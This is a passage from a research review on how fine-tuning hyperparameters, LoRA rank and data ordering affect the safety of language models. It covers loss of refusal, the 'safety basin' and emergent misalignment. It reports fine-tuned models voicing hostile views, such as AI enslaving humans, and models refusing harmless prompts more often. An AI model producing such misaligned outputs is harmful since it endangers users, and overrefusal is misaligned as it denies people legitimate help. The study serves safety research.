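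In the worst case reported, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from near zero to 85.7 per cent. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on a set of science questions by only about 10 per cent. A developer could easily accept that drop as an ordinary side effect of specializing a model, although it doesn't count as flat by the standard used here.

### How far the weights travel

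With $N$ examples, $E$ epochs and a batch of $B$ examples, training takes $K = NE/B$ steps. The AdamW optimizer rescales the gradient so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ or less at each step. The distance a weight can travel from its starting value is therefore limited to about

$$\eta K = \frac{\eta N E}{B}$$

A weight gets that far only if every step points the same way. If the steps pointed in random directions, the distance would grow as $\eta\sqrt{K}$. Real training falls between these two cases. In both, a lower learning rate or a larger batch keeps the model closer to its aligned starting point, and extra epochs take it further away.

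*Gradient accumulation* adds up the gradients of several batches before taking one step. Developers use it to save memory, but it affects the weights essentially as a larger batch would. Dolly has about 14,400 examples, so an epoch with a batch of 16 takes 900 steps. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, no weight can move much more than 0.018 over the epoch. Accumulating 20 batches per step reduces the epoch to 45 steps and the limit to about 0.0009.

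### The safety basin

How far fine-tuning moves a model's weights matters most if safety disappears suddenly at some distance. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* that it does. They took four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and moved the weights of each in random directions, scaling the movement to the size of each layer. At a series of distances, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted refusals with a keyword rule. Each model kept refusing within some distance of its original weights, then stopped almost completely over a short further distance. They call the safe region a *safety basin*. Accuracy on questions about mathematics, history and policy instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually in every direction.

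If fine-tuning behaves the same way, a capability score would not predict the threshold at which refusal goes from nearly intact to nearly absent, because the score changes slowly on both sides of it.

However, training does not move weights in random directions. Springer and colleagues' analysis suggests that random movement mostly misses the few directions that matter for safety, so a basin that looks wide in random directions may be narrow in the direction of training. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the weights of three models could move in two directions before the models became unsafe. The models tolerated movements 13 to 67 times larger along the direction from their unaligned to their aligned weights than along the direction in which harmful training examples push them.

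The fine-tuning runs in Peng and colleagues' study also used harmful examples. Training Llama-2 on 100 of them for five epochs took it out of the basin and raised its attack success rate to 95.4 per cent. When the researchers added 100 safe examples and trained for ten epochs, the rate was 0.2 per cent. The safer model had trained for longer, so the direction in which the weights move must matter as well as the distance. The basin is a reasonable explanation for the damage done by harmless data, but these experiments did not test it.

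### Kim and colleagues' sweep

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) tests these settings most directly. It argues that poor optimization choices caused much of the damage in earlier work, and that fine-tuning on harmless data need not do so much harm.

The main experiments fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, with batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256, learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, and gradient accumulation over 1, 5, 10 and 20 batches. A smaller sweep on Llama-3.2-1B included learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁶ down to 2 × 10⁻⁸. Models learn more slowly with gentle settings, so these runs got extra epochs.

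For safety, the researchers gave each model 520 harmful requests from a benchmark called AdvBench and counted an answer as unsafe if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. A judge model, GPT-4o, also scored the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The headline metric was MT-Bench, a set of varied conversational tasks on which GPT-4o graded answers from 1 to 10. The results for Llama-2 were:

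| Data | Training | Attack success rate | Judge's harm score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Default settings | 15.96% | 1.594 | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Best-tuned settings | 4.62% | 1.338 | 4.89 |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 2.70% | 1.024 | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Default settings | 18.46% | 1.634 | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Best-tuned settings | 8.08% | 1.340 | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 3.08% | 1.052 | 5.38 |

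On Dolly, tuning the hyperparameters reduced the number of unsafe answers from 83 to 24, while the MT-Bench score rose slightly. In the sweep, larger batches, lower learning rates and more gradient accumulation all tended to lower the attack success rate at similar MT-Bench scores. Models whose weights had moved further from the original also tended to be less safe. When the researchers added random noise to the original weights, refusals disappeared at a noise level where the MT-Bench score was still falling slowly. These results fit the idea of a basin, a region around the original weights in which the model stays safe.

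Kim and colleagues' choice of baseline makes the improvement look more general than it is. Their default was a batch of 8 on each of two processors, a setting they attribute to Qi and colleagues. But Qi and colleagues used a batch of 128 for their harmless data, at the same learning rate, and still found harmful answers to 16.1 per cent of requests after training on Alpaca. The two studies used different test prompts and judges, so their rates are not directly comparable, but small batches can't fully explain the earlier result.

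The training data also matters. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction collection, the attack success rate was zero, so better settings could not lower it.

### Did utility stay the same?

An MT-Bench gain of 0.43 points on a ten-point scale is probably within the noise. The standard version has 80 questions, so if question scores had a standard deviation of 2.5, their average would have a standard error of about 0.28. Kim and colleagues' tables suggest that the uncertainty is at least this large, since the default Dolly model scores 4.46 on MT-Bench in one and 3.88 in another, with the same attack success rate in both. The tuned model may therefore be no better than the default, but there is no sign that it is much worse.

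MT-Bench could miss a loss elsewhere, however. Kim and colleagues also used harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks. With the tuned settings, Llama-2's compliance with these prompts fell from 80.5 to 74.8 per cent, Qwen2.5-3B's fell by 8.6 points and Phi-3's fell by 5.2. Part of the safety gain may therefore come from the models refusing more requests of every kind. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose in all three models.

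Another problem with using MT-Bench to show that gentle settings have no drawbacks is that Llama-2-7B-Chat could already follow instructions before it was fine-tuned on Dolly. A model that learned almost nothing from Dolly might therefore still score well. Scores on held-out Dolly examples would better show whether the two models had learned equally.

The measured safety gain depends on the judge. Kim and colleagues' keyword rule counts any answer containing "illegal" or "unethical" as safe, even if the answer goes on to give instructions. It can also miss refusals in unfamiliar wording, which would inflate the attack success rate.

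The judge model's scores showed a smaller improvement. The mean harm score fell from 1.594 to 1.338. If every answer scored either 1 or 5, this would mean that the share scoring 5 fell from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent, a gain of about six percentage points instead of eleven. This conversion is rough because real answers also get intermediate scores. Results on other prompts were mixed. Unsafe answers fell from 8.6 to 5.0 per cent on one set of harmful instructions and from 57.5 to 48.9 per cent on jailbreaks, but toxic continuations of web text rose slightly, from 5.7 to 6.4 per cent.

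The effect of the extra epochs is hard to separate from the effect of the settings. Kim and colleagues found that longer training at a lower learning rate reduced the attack success rate from 15.56 to 8.56 per cent, with MT-Bench at about 3.9. Under the distance formula, the attack success rate should have risen if a longer path is always more dangerous.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, saw a similar pattern in newer models. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on tasks with checkable answers, using LoRA with two ranks and two choices of layers. Harmful answers generally increased in the first one or two epochs and then decreased, while accuracy kept improving. By the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. A developer who stopped early to save money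 could therefore end up with a less accurate and less safe model than longer training would have produced.

A fall in harmful answers late in training can also mean that the model has stopped giving useful answers to anything. Some of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models learned multiple-choice tasks so narrowly that they answered harmful requests with a single letter. The safety classifier labelled many of these letters unsafe, so useless answers can make a model seem either safer or less safe than it is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing settings by task accuracy, then checking both safety and whether the answers are coherent.

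Kim and colleagues report one value for each configuration, without a spread across seeds, and selected the best-tuned model after trying many settings. Some of that model's advantage may be luck, given how much the fine-tuning seed alone can change refusal. They also don't list the exact settings behind the 4.62 per cent, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning rate, batch size or epochs.

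The paper tested only small models, none newer than 2024, but the effect also appears in models other than Llama-2. With Dolly, tuning the training settings lowered the AdvBench rate from 63.5 to 13.3 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0 to 18.3 per cent in Phi-3. These falls are much larger than Llama-2's, but the paper gives no MT-Bench scores for them.

### Averaging the weights

Finding good settings takes many training runs, so Kim and colleagues also proposed a method that works at the default learning rate and a small batch. It keeps an exponential moving average of the weights:

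$$\bar\theta_t = m\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-m)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current weights, $\bar\theta_t$ is the average, and $m$ is the share kept from the previous average. Averaging is meant to retain some of the original model and avoid abrupt changes. With $m = 0.25$ and an update at every step, the attack success rate on Dolly fell to 2.70 per cent. Compliance with the harmless prompts was 80.0 per cent, almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, so this model did not become safer simply by refusing more.

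The formula does not explain why this works so well. If the average starts at the original weights, their share of it after $t$ steps is $m^t$, which for $m = 0.25$ is less than one part in a million after ten steps. If training instead continues from the average after each step, the method is almost the same as multiplying the learning rate by 0.75.

The result for $m = 0.01$ is even harder to explain. On either reading, this setting should be nearly identical to ordinary fine-tuning, yet Kim and colleagues report an attack success rate of 10.19 per cent, compared with 15.96 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. Either their code does something that the formula leaves out, or two almost identical runs can differ by nearly six points. Such variation between runs would make the gain from tuning the settings much less certain.

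A simpler experiment supports the general idea better. Kim and colleagues mixed the fine-tuned model's weights with the original model's in different proportions. A larger share of the original weights lowered the attack success rate, while MT-Bench scores stayed relatively steady.

### The strength of a LoRA update

LoRA also limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, it gave an AdvBench rate of 3.7 per cent on Dolly, but compliance with harmless prompts fell to 73.3 per cent. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the early loss of refusals but helped less as the fine-tuning set grew.

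Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested the scaling value $\alpha/r$, which multiplies the LoRA update. They compared values of 2 and 8, which they treat as roughly a fourfold difference in learning rate. Three small models each trained for one epoch on 1,000 harmless examples in English, Portuguese or Hindi, with three seeds for every combination. The table gives the average percentage of SORRY-Bench requests, asked in English, that each model fulfilled:

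| Model | Before fine-tuning | Training language | Scaling 2 | Scaling 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2 | English | 44.1 | 65.5 | +21.4 |
| | | Portuguese | 36.8 | 72.0 | +35.2 |
| | | Hindi | 44.8 | 76.8 | +32.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5 | English | 35.0 | 38.4 | +3.4 |
| | | Portuguese | 42.1 | 49.5 | +7.4 |
| | | Hindi | 43.0 | 50.5 | +7.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2 | English | 66.8 | 69.8 | +3.0 |
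| | | Portuguese | 68.6 | 72.5 | +3.9 |
| | | Hindi | 46.0 | 36.5 | −9.5 |

The differences for Gemma are far larger than the nine-point range Fraser and colleagues found between single runs with different seeds. Chance could explain any one of Llama's three small differences, but they all go in the same direction. Qwen became less compliant after every kind of fine-tuning, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that this very small model was simply getting worse.

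The pattern changes with the language of the test. When the prompts were in Hindi, the stronger scaling made almost no difference to the Hindi-trained Gemma's compliance (43.3 and 42.0 per cent) and lowered the Hindi-trained Llama's from 25.3 to 13.7 per cent. An English-only test would have been misleading about the setting's effect for Hindi speakers.

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that safety and capability are largely decoupled, because the relation between compliance and scores on a short general-knowledge test differed from model to model. But they don't report separate capability scores for the two scalings. In Gemma, the model with by far the largest effect, versions that scored higher on the test also tended to comply more, so the stronger scaling may have made Gemma both more capable and less safe.

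### Staying close by design

If the weights are safest near their starting point, penalizing dangerous movement should make the choice of learning rate matter less. Yang and colleagues' method, AsFT, penalizes movement perpendicular to the direction from the unaligned to the aligned model. They compared it, across a range of learning rates, with two defences that add safety examples to the training data. With those two defences, harmful answers stayed low only in a narrow range of learning rates and rose quickly outside it. AsFT kept them low over a wider range.

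In their default setup, a tenth of the training examples were harmful, so the sweep is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. After ordinary LoRA training on clean news-classification data, their model gave harmful answers to only 2.4 per cent of requests. They also don't mention accuracy when discussing the sweep, which matters because a model can stay safe simply because it hasn't learned its task.

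Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, retested AsFT on Qwen-3.5-4B, with three seeds and training data that was half harmful. After training on school mathematics problems, the AsFT model gave harmful answers to 35 per cent of requests, compared with 64 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. But it solved only 14 per cent of the problems, compared with 63 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning and 17 per cent before this training. Yang and colleagues had reported a small gain in mathematics accuracy on Llama-2, so AsFT's effect on accuracy seems to depend on the model and the training recipe.

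On an easier task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, AsFT lowered harmful answers from 55 to 37 per cent and accuracy only from 97 to 95 per cent. The safety-trained model already scored 94 per cent before fine-tuning and had little left to learn, so the small change in accuracy is weak evidence that a safer setting does not impair learning.

### Which settings moved safety alone?

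Only Kim and colleagues report both a measured change in safety and a headline metric that stayed roughly flat. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and epochs together lowered Llama-2's attack success rate by 11.3 points when it was fine-tuned on Dolly and 10.4 points on Alpaca, while MT-Bench scores changed by +0.43 and −0.31. Weight averaging lowered the attack success rate by 13.3 points on Dolly and hardly reduced compliance with harmless prompts, so it is the better example of safety changing alone.

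These figures rely on keyword matching and single runs. For the tuned settings on Dolly, the judge model's scores suggest a change nearer six points, about the same as the unexplained gap between two nearly identical runs. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because it recurs in three model families and Qi and colleagues had already found more damage with higher learning rates and smaller batches. The LoRA scaling produced the largest measured change from a single setting, up to 35 points, but without capability scores at each value we can't tell whether capability changed too.

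## Training length and learning rate when narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of flawed examples can make it give hostile or harmful answers on subjects that the examples never mention. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*, and Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in February 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the published version, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans.

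The training examples contain only code, so they do not fully determine how the model behaves on other subjects. Training length, learning rate and LoRA rank may help determine that behaviour.

### Checkpoints every few steps

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, argue that emergent misalignment mostly comes from training for too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code, using two seeds for nearly all of them. Since any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned, they also trained a control version of each model on secure code for the same kind of task. Each run used rank-32 LoRA and a batch size of 128, and made one pass through 5,400 examples in about 43 steps. They saved a checkpoint every few steps.

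Betley and colleagues' 20 per cent rate of misaligned answers came from eight questions they chose because those questions had produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore wrote a larger test of 240 unfinished sentences on themes such as deception, violence and power seeking. Each model completed every sentence three times, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. When given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version described threatening the person with a gun.

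They counted a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly lower than its secure-code version. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard with both seeds, and three other models met it with one. For these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint without a significant difference:

| Model | Seed | Final gap in alignment score | Last safe step, of 40 | Task learned by then |
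|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |

The last column shows how insecure the model's code had become on held-out tasks, as a share of the change over the whole run, and averages 93 per cent. *Early stopping* (keeping an earlier checkpoint instead of the final one) would have avoided detectable misalignment in five of the seven runs while preserving at least 90 per cent of the task learning.

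The clearest case is DeepSeek-V3.1, whose task score was already near its maximum after eight steps and about 1,000 examples. The remaining 32 steps raised that score by at most seven percentage points but lowered alignment by three to four points on a ten-point scale. A developer who looked only at the task score would have had little reason to prefer the earlier checkpoint.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give access to intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points, a reduction of 76.5 per cent, while the model kept 97.7 per cent of its task performance. Over the same number of steps, the weights can move at most 3 per cent as far as they could at the default rate. The default was evidently much higher than this task required. They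 tried only this one reduced rate, so the result does not show where between 0.03 and 1 times the default the misalignment begins.

A refusal test would have missed almost all of this misalignment. At the default learning rate, the insecure-code GPT-4o refused 98.1 per cent of requests on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts, compared with 99.0 per cent for the secure-code version. The insecure-code model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, was 63.5 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent for the control.

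### How safe is a safe checkpoint?

A checkpoint counted as safe if its difference from the control had a p-value of at least 0.05, which is easier to reach when the test is noisy. The noise was considerable for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, whose final gap of 2.29 points had a p-value of 0.010, which implies a standard error of about 0.9. If earlier checkpoints were as noisy, a gap of 1.7 points would have passed as safe, and that is larger than Qwen3-235B's entire effect of 1.0 to 1.2 points. Choosing the latest checkpoint that passes also favours checkpoints that pass by chance. The finding for DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 100 is more convincing because the measured gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply.

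A model can also pass one safety test while failing another. TruthfulQA scores fell significantly in 13 runs. In 11 of them, early stopping could prevent the fall after the model had learned an average of 99 per cent of the task. In the other two, truthfulness declined before the model had learned much of the task. In one of these, the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run in the table, the alignment score passed until step 36, but the model had learned only 5.9 per cent of the task at the last checkpoint without a significant loss of truthfulness.

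Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether early stopping prevents misalignment or only hides it, by adding instructions that told the model to be evil or malicious. Under the "evil" instruction, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45 per cent of the time, closer to the secure-code control (36 per cent) than to the fully trained model (74 per cent). In Qwen3-235B, however, early stopping seems to have suppressed the behaviour without removing it. Under hostile or code-related instructions, the early-stopped version gave misaligned completions 43 to 48 per cent of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52 to 53 per cent and far above the control's 21 to 27 per cent.

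### Medical advice

Early stopping failed on the main alignment test when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became significantly misaligned, and one had no safe checkpoint. The other 11 had their last safe checkpoint within the first four steps, when they had completed 38.6 per cent of the learning on average and none had reached 90 per cent.

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between the training data and the test. Many of the unfinished sentences concern harm and human safety, and the medical examples directly teach disregard for patients' safety. Insecure code is much less related to those sentences. TruthfulQA also overlaps less with the medical data, and only seven of the 12 models became less truthful. Stopping training early, after at least 90 per cent of the learning, would have prevented this in four of these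 seven. Schreiber and Goldstein report the success rate as four out of six because they exclude the model with no safe checkpoint.

However, the 93 per cent for code and the 38.6 per cent for medicine are not on the same scale. Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress for code by how insecure the model's output had become, and for medicine by how far the training loss had fallen. This difference also matters for a second study, which at first seems to contradict theirs.

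### Twenty-nine learning-rate schedules

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to learn a harmful narrow task equally well with less broad misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule. In some runs, the learning rate declined smoothly, with or without restarts, after a warm-up of 5, 30 or 80 steps out of about 300. In others, it repeatedly rose and fell. The paper's workshop abstract gives a total of 29 schedules and reports no case in which an equal or lower training loss came with better alignment.

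To reach this conclusion, the full paper compares every pair of runs and reports the largest alignment advantage held by a run that also had the lower loss. On the 24 questions from the original work, that advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and about 4 points. The real advantage is probably even smaller, because the largest difference among the 406 possible pairs of 29 runs will partly reflect noise.

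Runs with a higher loss tended to be better aligned. The correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful subjects and about 0.51 on 200 general questions. Misalignment also usually increased as the loss fell in other models and datasets, including insecure code.

The schedules were less varied than their number suggests. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate produced very similar loss curves, and the smoothly declining ones also converged. The experiment therefore shows that the schedule's shape made little difference for one model and one dataset, but it is weaker evidence about settings that change the training more.

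### Task score and training loss

Schreiber and Goldstein found checkpoints that had learned the task without becoming detectably misaligned, while Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment tracked learning closely. These results are compatible if the task score levels off before the loss does.

Suppose that at one point in a program, the model must choose between a safe line and an unsafe one, and the training examples always use the unsafe line. The loss at that point is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the unsafe line:

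| Probability of the unsafe line | Loss | Line written at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | Unsafe |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | Unsafe |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | Unsafe |

The finished code would get the same test result in all three rows, but the loss is still falling, so training continues to change the weights. If misalignment depends on how far the loss has fallen, it can grow long after the task score has reached its maximum.

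This would explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 could stop at step 8 without losing much of the task. The earlier checkpoint would still have had a higher training loss, so it would fit Zhang and colleagues' pattern. The medical results are also consistent with this explanation, since Schreiber and Goldstein found no model that stayed aligned while keeping 90 per cent of its progress as measured by loss. But they report only the task score for early stopping on code, and the two studies used different models and data, so the explanation still needs a direct test on the same checkpoints.

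Whether safety changes without a change in the headline metric depends on which metric the developer uses. After step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1's alignment changed while its task score barely did. Training loss, however, probably improved as alignment worsened, so a developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss would tend to choose the most misaligned one.

Longer training can also defeat a defence that works at first. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalizes changes in selected internal features during fine-tuning. The method was robust over one epoch, but misalignment eventually returned with further training, even with the penalty still in place. A developer who tests such a method after one epoch and then trains for several could lose its protection without noticing.

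### LoRA rank

LoRA rank seems to affect misalignment in a way that training loss alone does not explain. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) reports a FAR.AI experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one of the models in which Betley and colleagues had found the effect. The experiment tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds for each. Loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as the rank increased, but misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50 and then declined. Zhang and colleagues could not find this combination of lower loss and better alignment by changing the schedule.

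Cundy's explanation is that a LoRA update of limited rank has little capacity to build a new, specialized skill, so it more easily strengthens a broad trait the model already has that favours insecure code, such as a tendency to act like a malicious character. At very low ranks the update can change little of the model's behaviour, and at high ranks it can learn the coding habit without strengthening the broad trait.

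The evidence for the peak is weak. Only about 2 per cent of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about making a wish and one about making money quickly. Some misalignment remained at high ranks, where the explanation predicts little or none. To save memory, Cundy stored the model at lower precision for ranks above 192, so those runs differed from the others in precision as well as rank. Models with a lower loss also answered more often in code. The judge tends to rate such answers as incoherent, and the usual scoring rule counts an answer as misaligned only if it is coherent. Part of the decline at high ranks could therefore come from the scoring.

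Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, separated prose answers from code in a similar experiment on the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-32B:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of coherent prose answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
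| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Misalignment also fell among prose answers, so the shift towards code cannot explain the whole decline. Prose made up about 80 per cent of the answers at the lowest rank but only 12 per cent at the highest, so the prose result at the highest rank is based on roughly 100 answers. In this experiment, misalignment was worst at rank 1, with no peak at middle ranks. In both studies, a rank well above 50 was safer than one near 30, but their results for very low ranks conflict. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the same model, misalignment stayed at or below about 2 per cent at every rank.

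The last column of the table casts doubt on the idea that models trained at higher ranks learn the narrow task instead of a broad trait. Even at rank 64, Drake and Eberstadt's test found insecure code only 5.4 per cent of the time, and the rate did not rise steadily with rank. These models seem to have learned little of the task at any rank, whereas the GPT-4o model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned wrote insecure code in most of its answers.

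When Drake and Eberstadt updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, only 0.3 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 3.4 per cent for LoRA at rank 32. They repeated the full fine-tuning with learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and for one to three epochs, and never found more than 1.6 per cent of coherent prose answers misaligned. Raising the learning rate fivefold and training three times as long did not produce the effect, so overtraining cannot fully explain it. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22 per cent of the same model's answers misaligned, so the safety of a training method depends on the data it is used with.

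### Is the effect robust?

Schreiber and Goldstein found that fine-tuning on insecure code consistently caused misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. They also found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the size of the effect. But they set each model's learning rate with a scaling rule, so size and learning rate varied together. The correlation also depends heavily on a few very large models. Their medical experiment shows that smaller models are vulnerable too when the data is more potent.

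Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the effect is in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also in the opposite order. The first round of risky advice produced misalignment, as in earlier work. About 40 safe examples then seemed to remove it, and the model was then harder to misalign again.

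Rao and colleagues later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the cured model could become misaligned again. One plausible reason is that longer answers contain more tokens, so the safe examples had provided more training than the same number of risky ones. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than other researchers have claimed. Their length control supports a narrower conclusion, because it undermined the apparently quick and lasting cure but did not remove the original misalignment. The experiment also covers only one model and mainly one dataset.

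The format of the training data has a more direct effect on misalignment itself. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote the same material either as requests for advice or as code to complete. Changing the format lowered the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5 per cent, with the advice format being more harmful. They still regard emergent misalignment as a real and fairly predictable form of generalization. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to test prompts whose representations in the original model were closer to those of the training data (the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73). On their account, training on bad medical advice produces more misalignment on the usual tests because the advice resembles the test questions.

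Some of the disagreement comes from the measurements. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that a single misalignment rate measures the overall size of the effect reasonably well, but that models with similar rates can behave badly in different ways. The rate also depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and a loss of ability can look like a change in behaviour, as happened with the single-letter answers in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments.

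Researchers often choose a learning rate that keeps the model's answers readable enough to judge. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) selects one for each model and dataset so that the scoring excludes roughly 20 per cent of the final answers, mainly because they are incoherent, refusals or code. Differences between datasets may therefore partly reflect different learning rates.

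## What goes into the training data, and in what order

Developers decide how much of each kind of text a model trains on, and when. Each source's share of the training data is called its *mixture weight*. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes the usual aim as finding the weights that give the lowest loss on held-out text. Some developers fix the weights for the whole run, while others change them from stage to stage. Developers also add and remove sources while a model is in development, so *Olmix* (2026) proposes recomputing only the weights that a change affects. Its mixtures improved results on downstream tasks by 11.6 per cent over training without mixing.

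The overall weights do not show the order in which a model reads the sources. At each step, training moves the model on average by

$$-\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i\, g_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ is the average gradient on source $i$. A source with a constant weight of 0.01 supplies a hundredth of this sum, and the other sources can undo part of its effect. If the developer saves the same text for a final block, its weight is 1 throughout that block, and no other pretraining text follows. The model reads the same tokens in both cases but may end up behaving differently.

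Real training pipelines already introduce some sources late. Ettinger and colleagues report that two collections of instructions and answers supply 6.1 per cent of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining mix. That is about 0.1 per cent of all the tokens used to train the model by the end of that stage.

### Six copies of one model

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether the text a model was most recently trained on affects its later training. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1 per cent of the earlier amount, from a different source. The sources were educational web pages, web pages chosen by a different filter, writing about how AI systems should behave, safety text, mathematical web pages and synthetic educational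 text. The safety text consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal. They then went through the same preference training on 60,000 answer pairs from UltraFeedback, a general collection that does not target safety. Lu and colleagues repeated these stages with three seeds.

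After supervised fine-tuning, a developer would have had little reason to choose between the web and safety branches. They refused 89.5 and 88.2 per cent of harmful requests, and also differed by only about one point on instruction following and capability. To measure what happened next, Lu and colleagues define *refusal erosion* as the refusal rate a later stage removes:

$$E = R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}$$

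Here $R_{\text{before}}$ is the refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning and $R_{\text{after}}$ is the rate after the stage that follows. A final refusal rate alone could be high because the model started high or because it lost little, and erosion separates the two. The table gives the erosion under preference training, in percentage points:

| Harmful requests from | Web branch | Safety branch | Difference |
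|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The safety branch started 1.3 points lower than the web branch and finished about 7 points higher, at 64 per cent against 57. Across seeds, the average erosion had a standard deviation of 0.8 points in the web branch and 0.1 in the safety branch. The refusal rates come from a keyword rule, but a trained classifier scoring the same answers gave nearly the same difference between the branches.

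The seeds cover only the stages after pretraining, and each branch's final 500 million tokens of pretraining seem to have been run only once. Chang and colleagues found that models from separate pretraining runs on the same data can differ by several points in how often they refuse, so part of the 8.2-point difference could be due to chance differences between the two runs. Further experiments make it unlikely that chance explains all of it. The main branch went through the safety text 2.3 times, and a separate branch that went through it only once kept most of the advantage. In Pythia, a different model family, the web branch lost 25.3 points and the safety branch lost 10.5, although the two branches started from different scores.

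### Content and position

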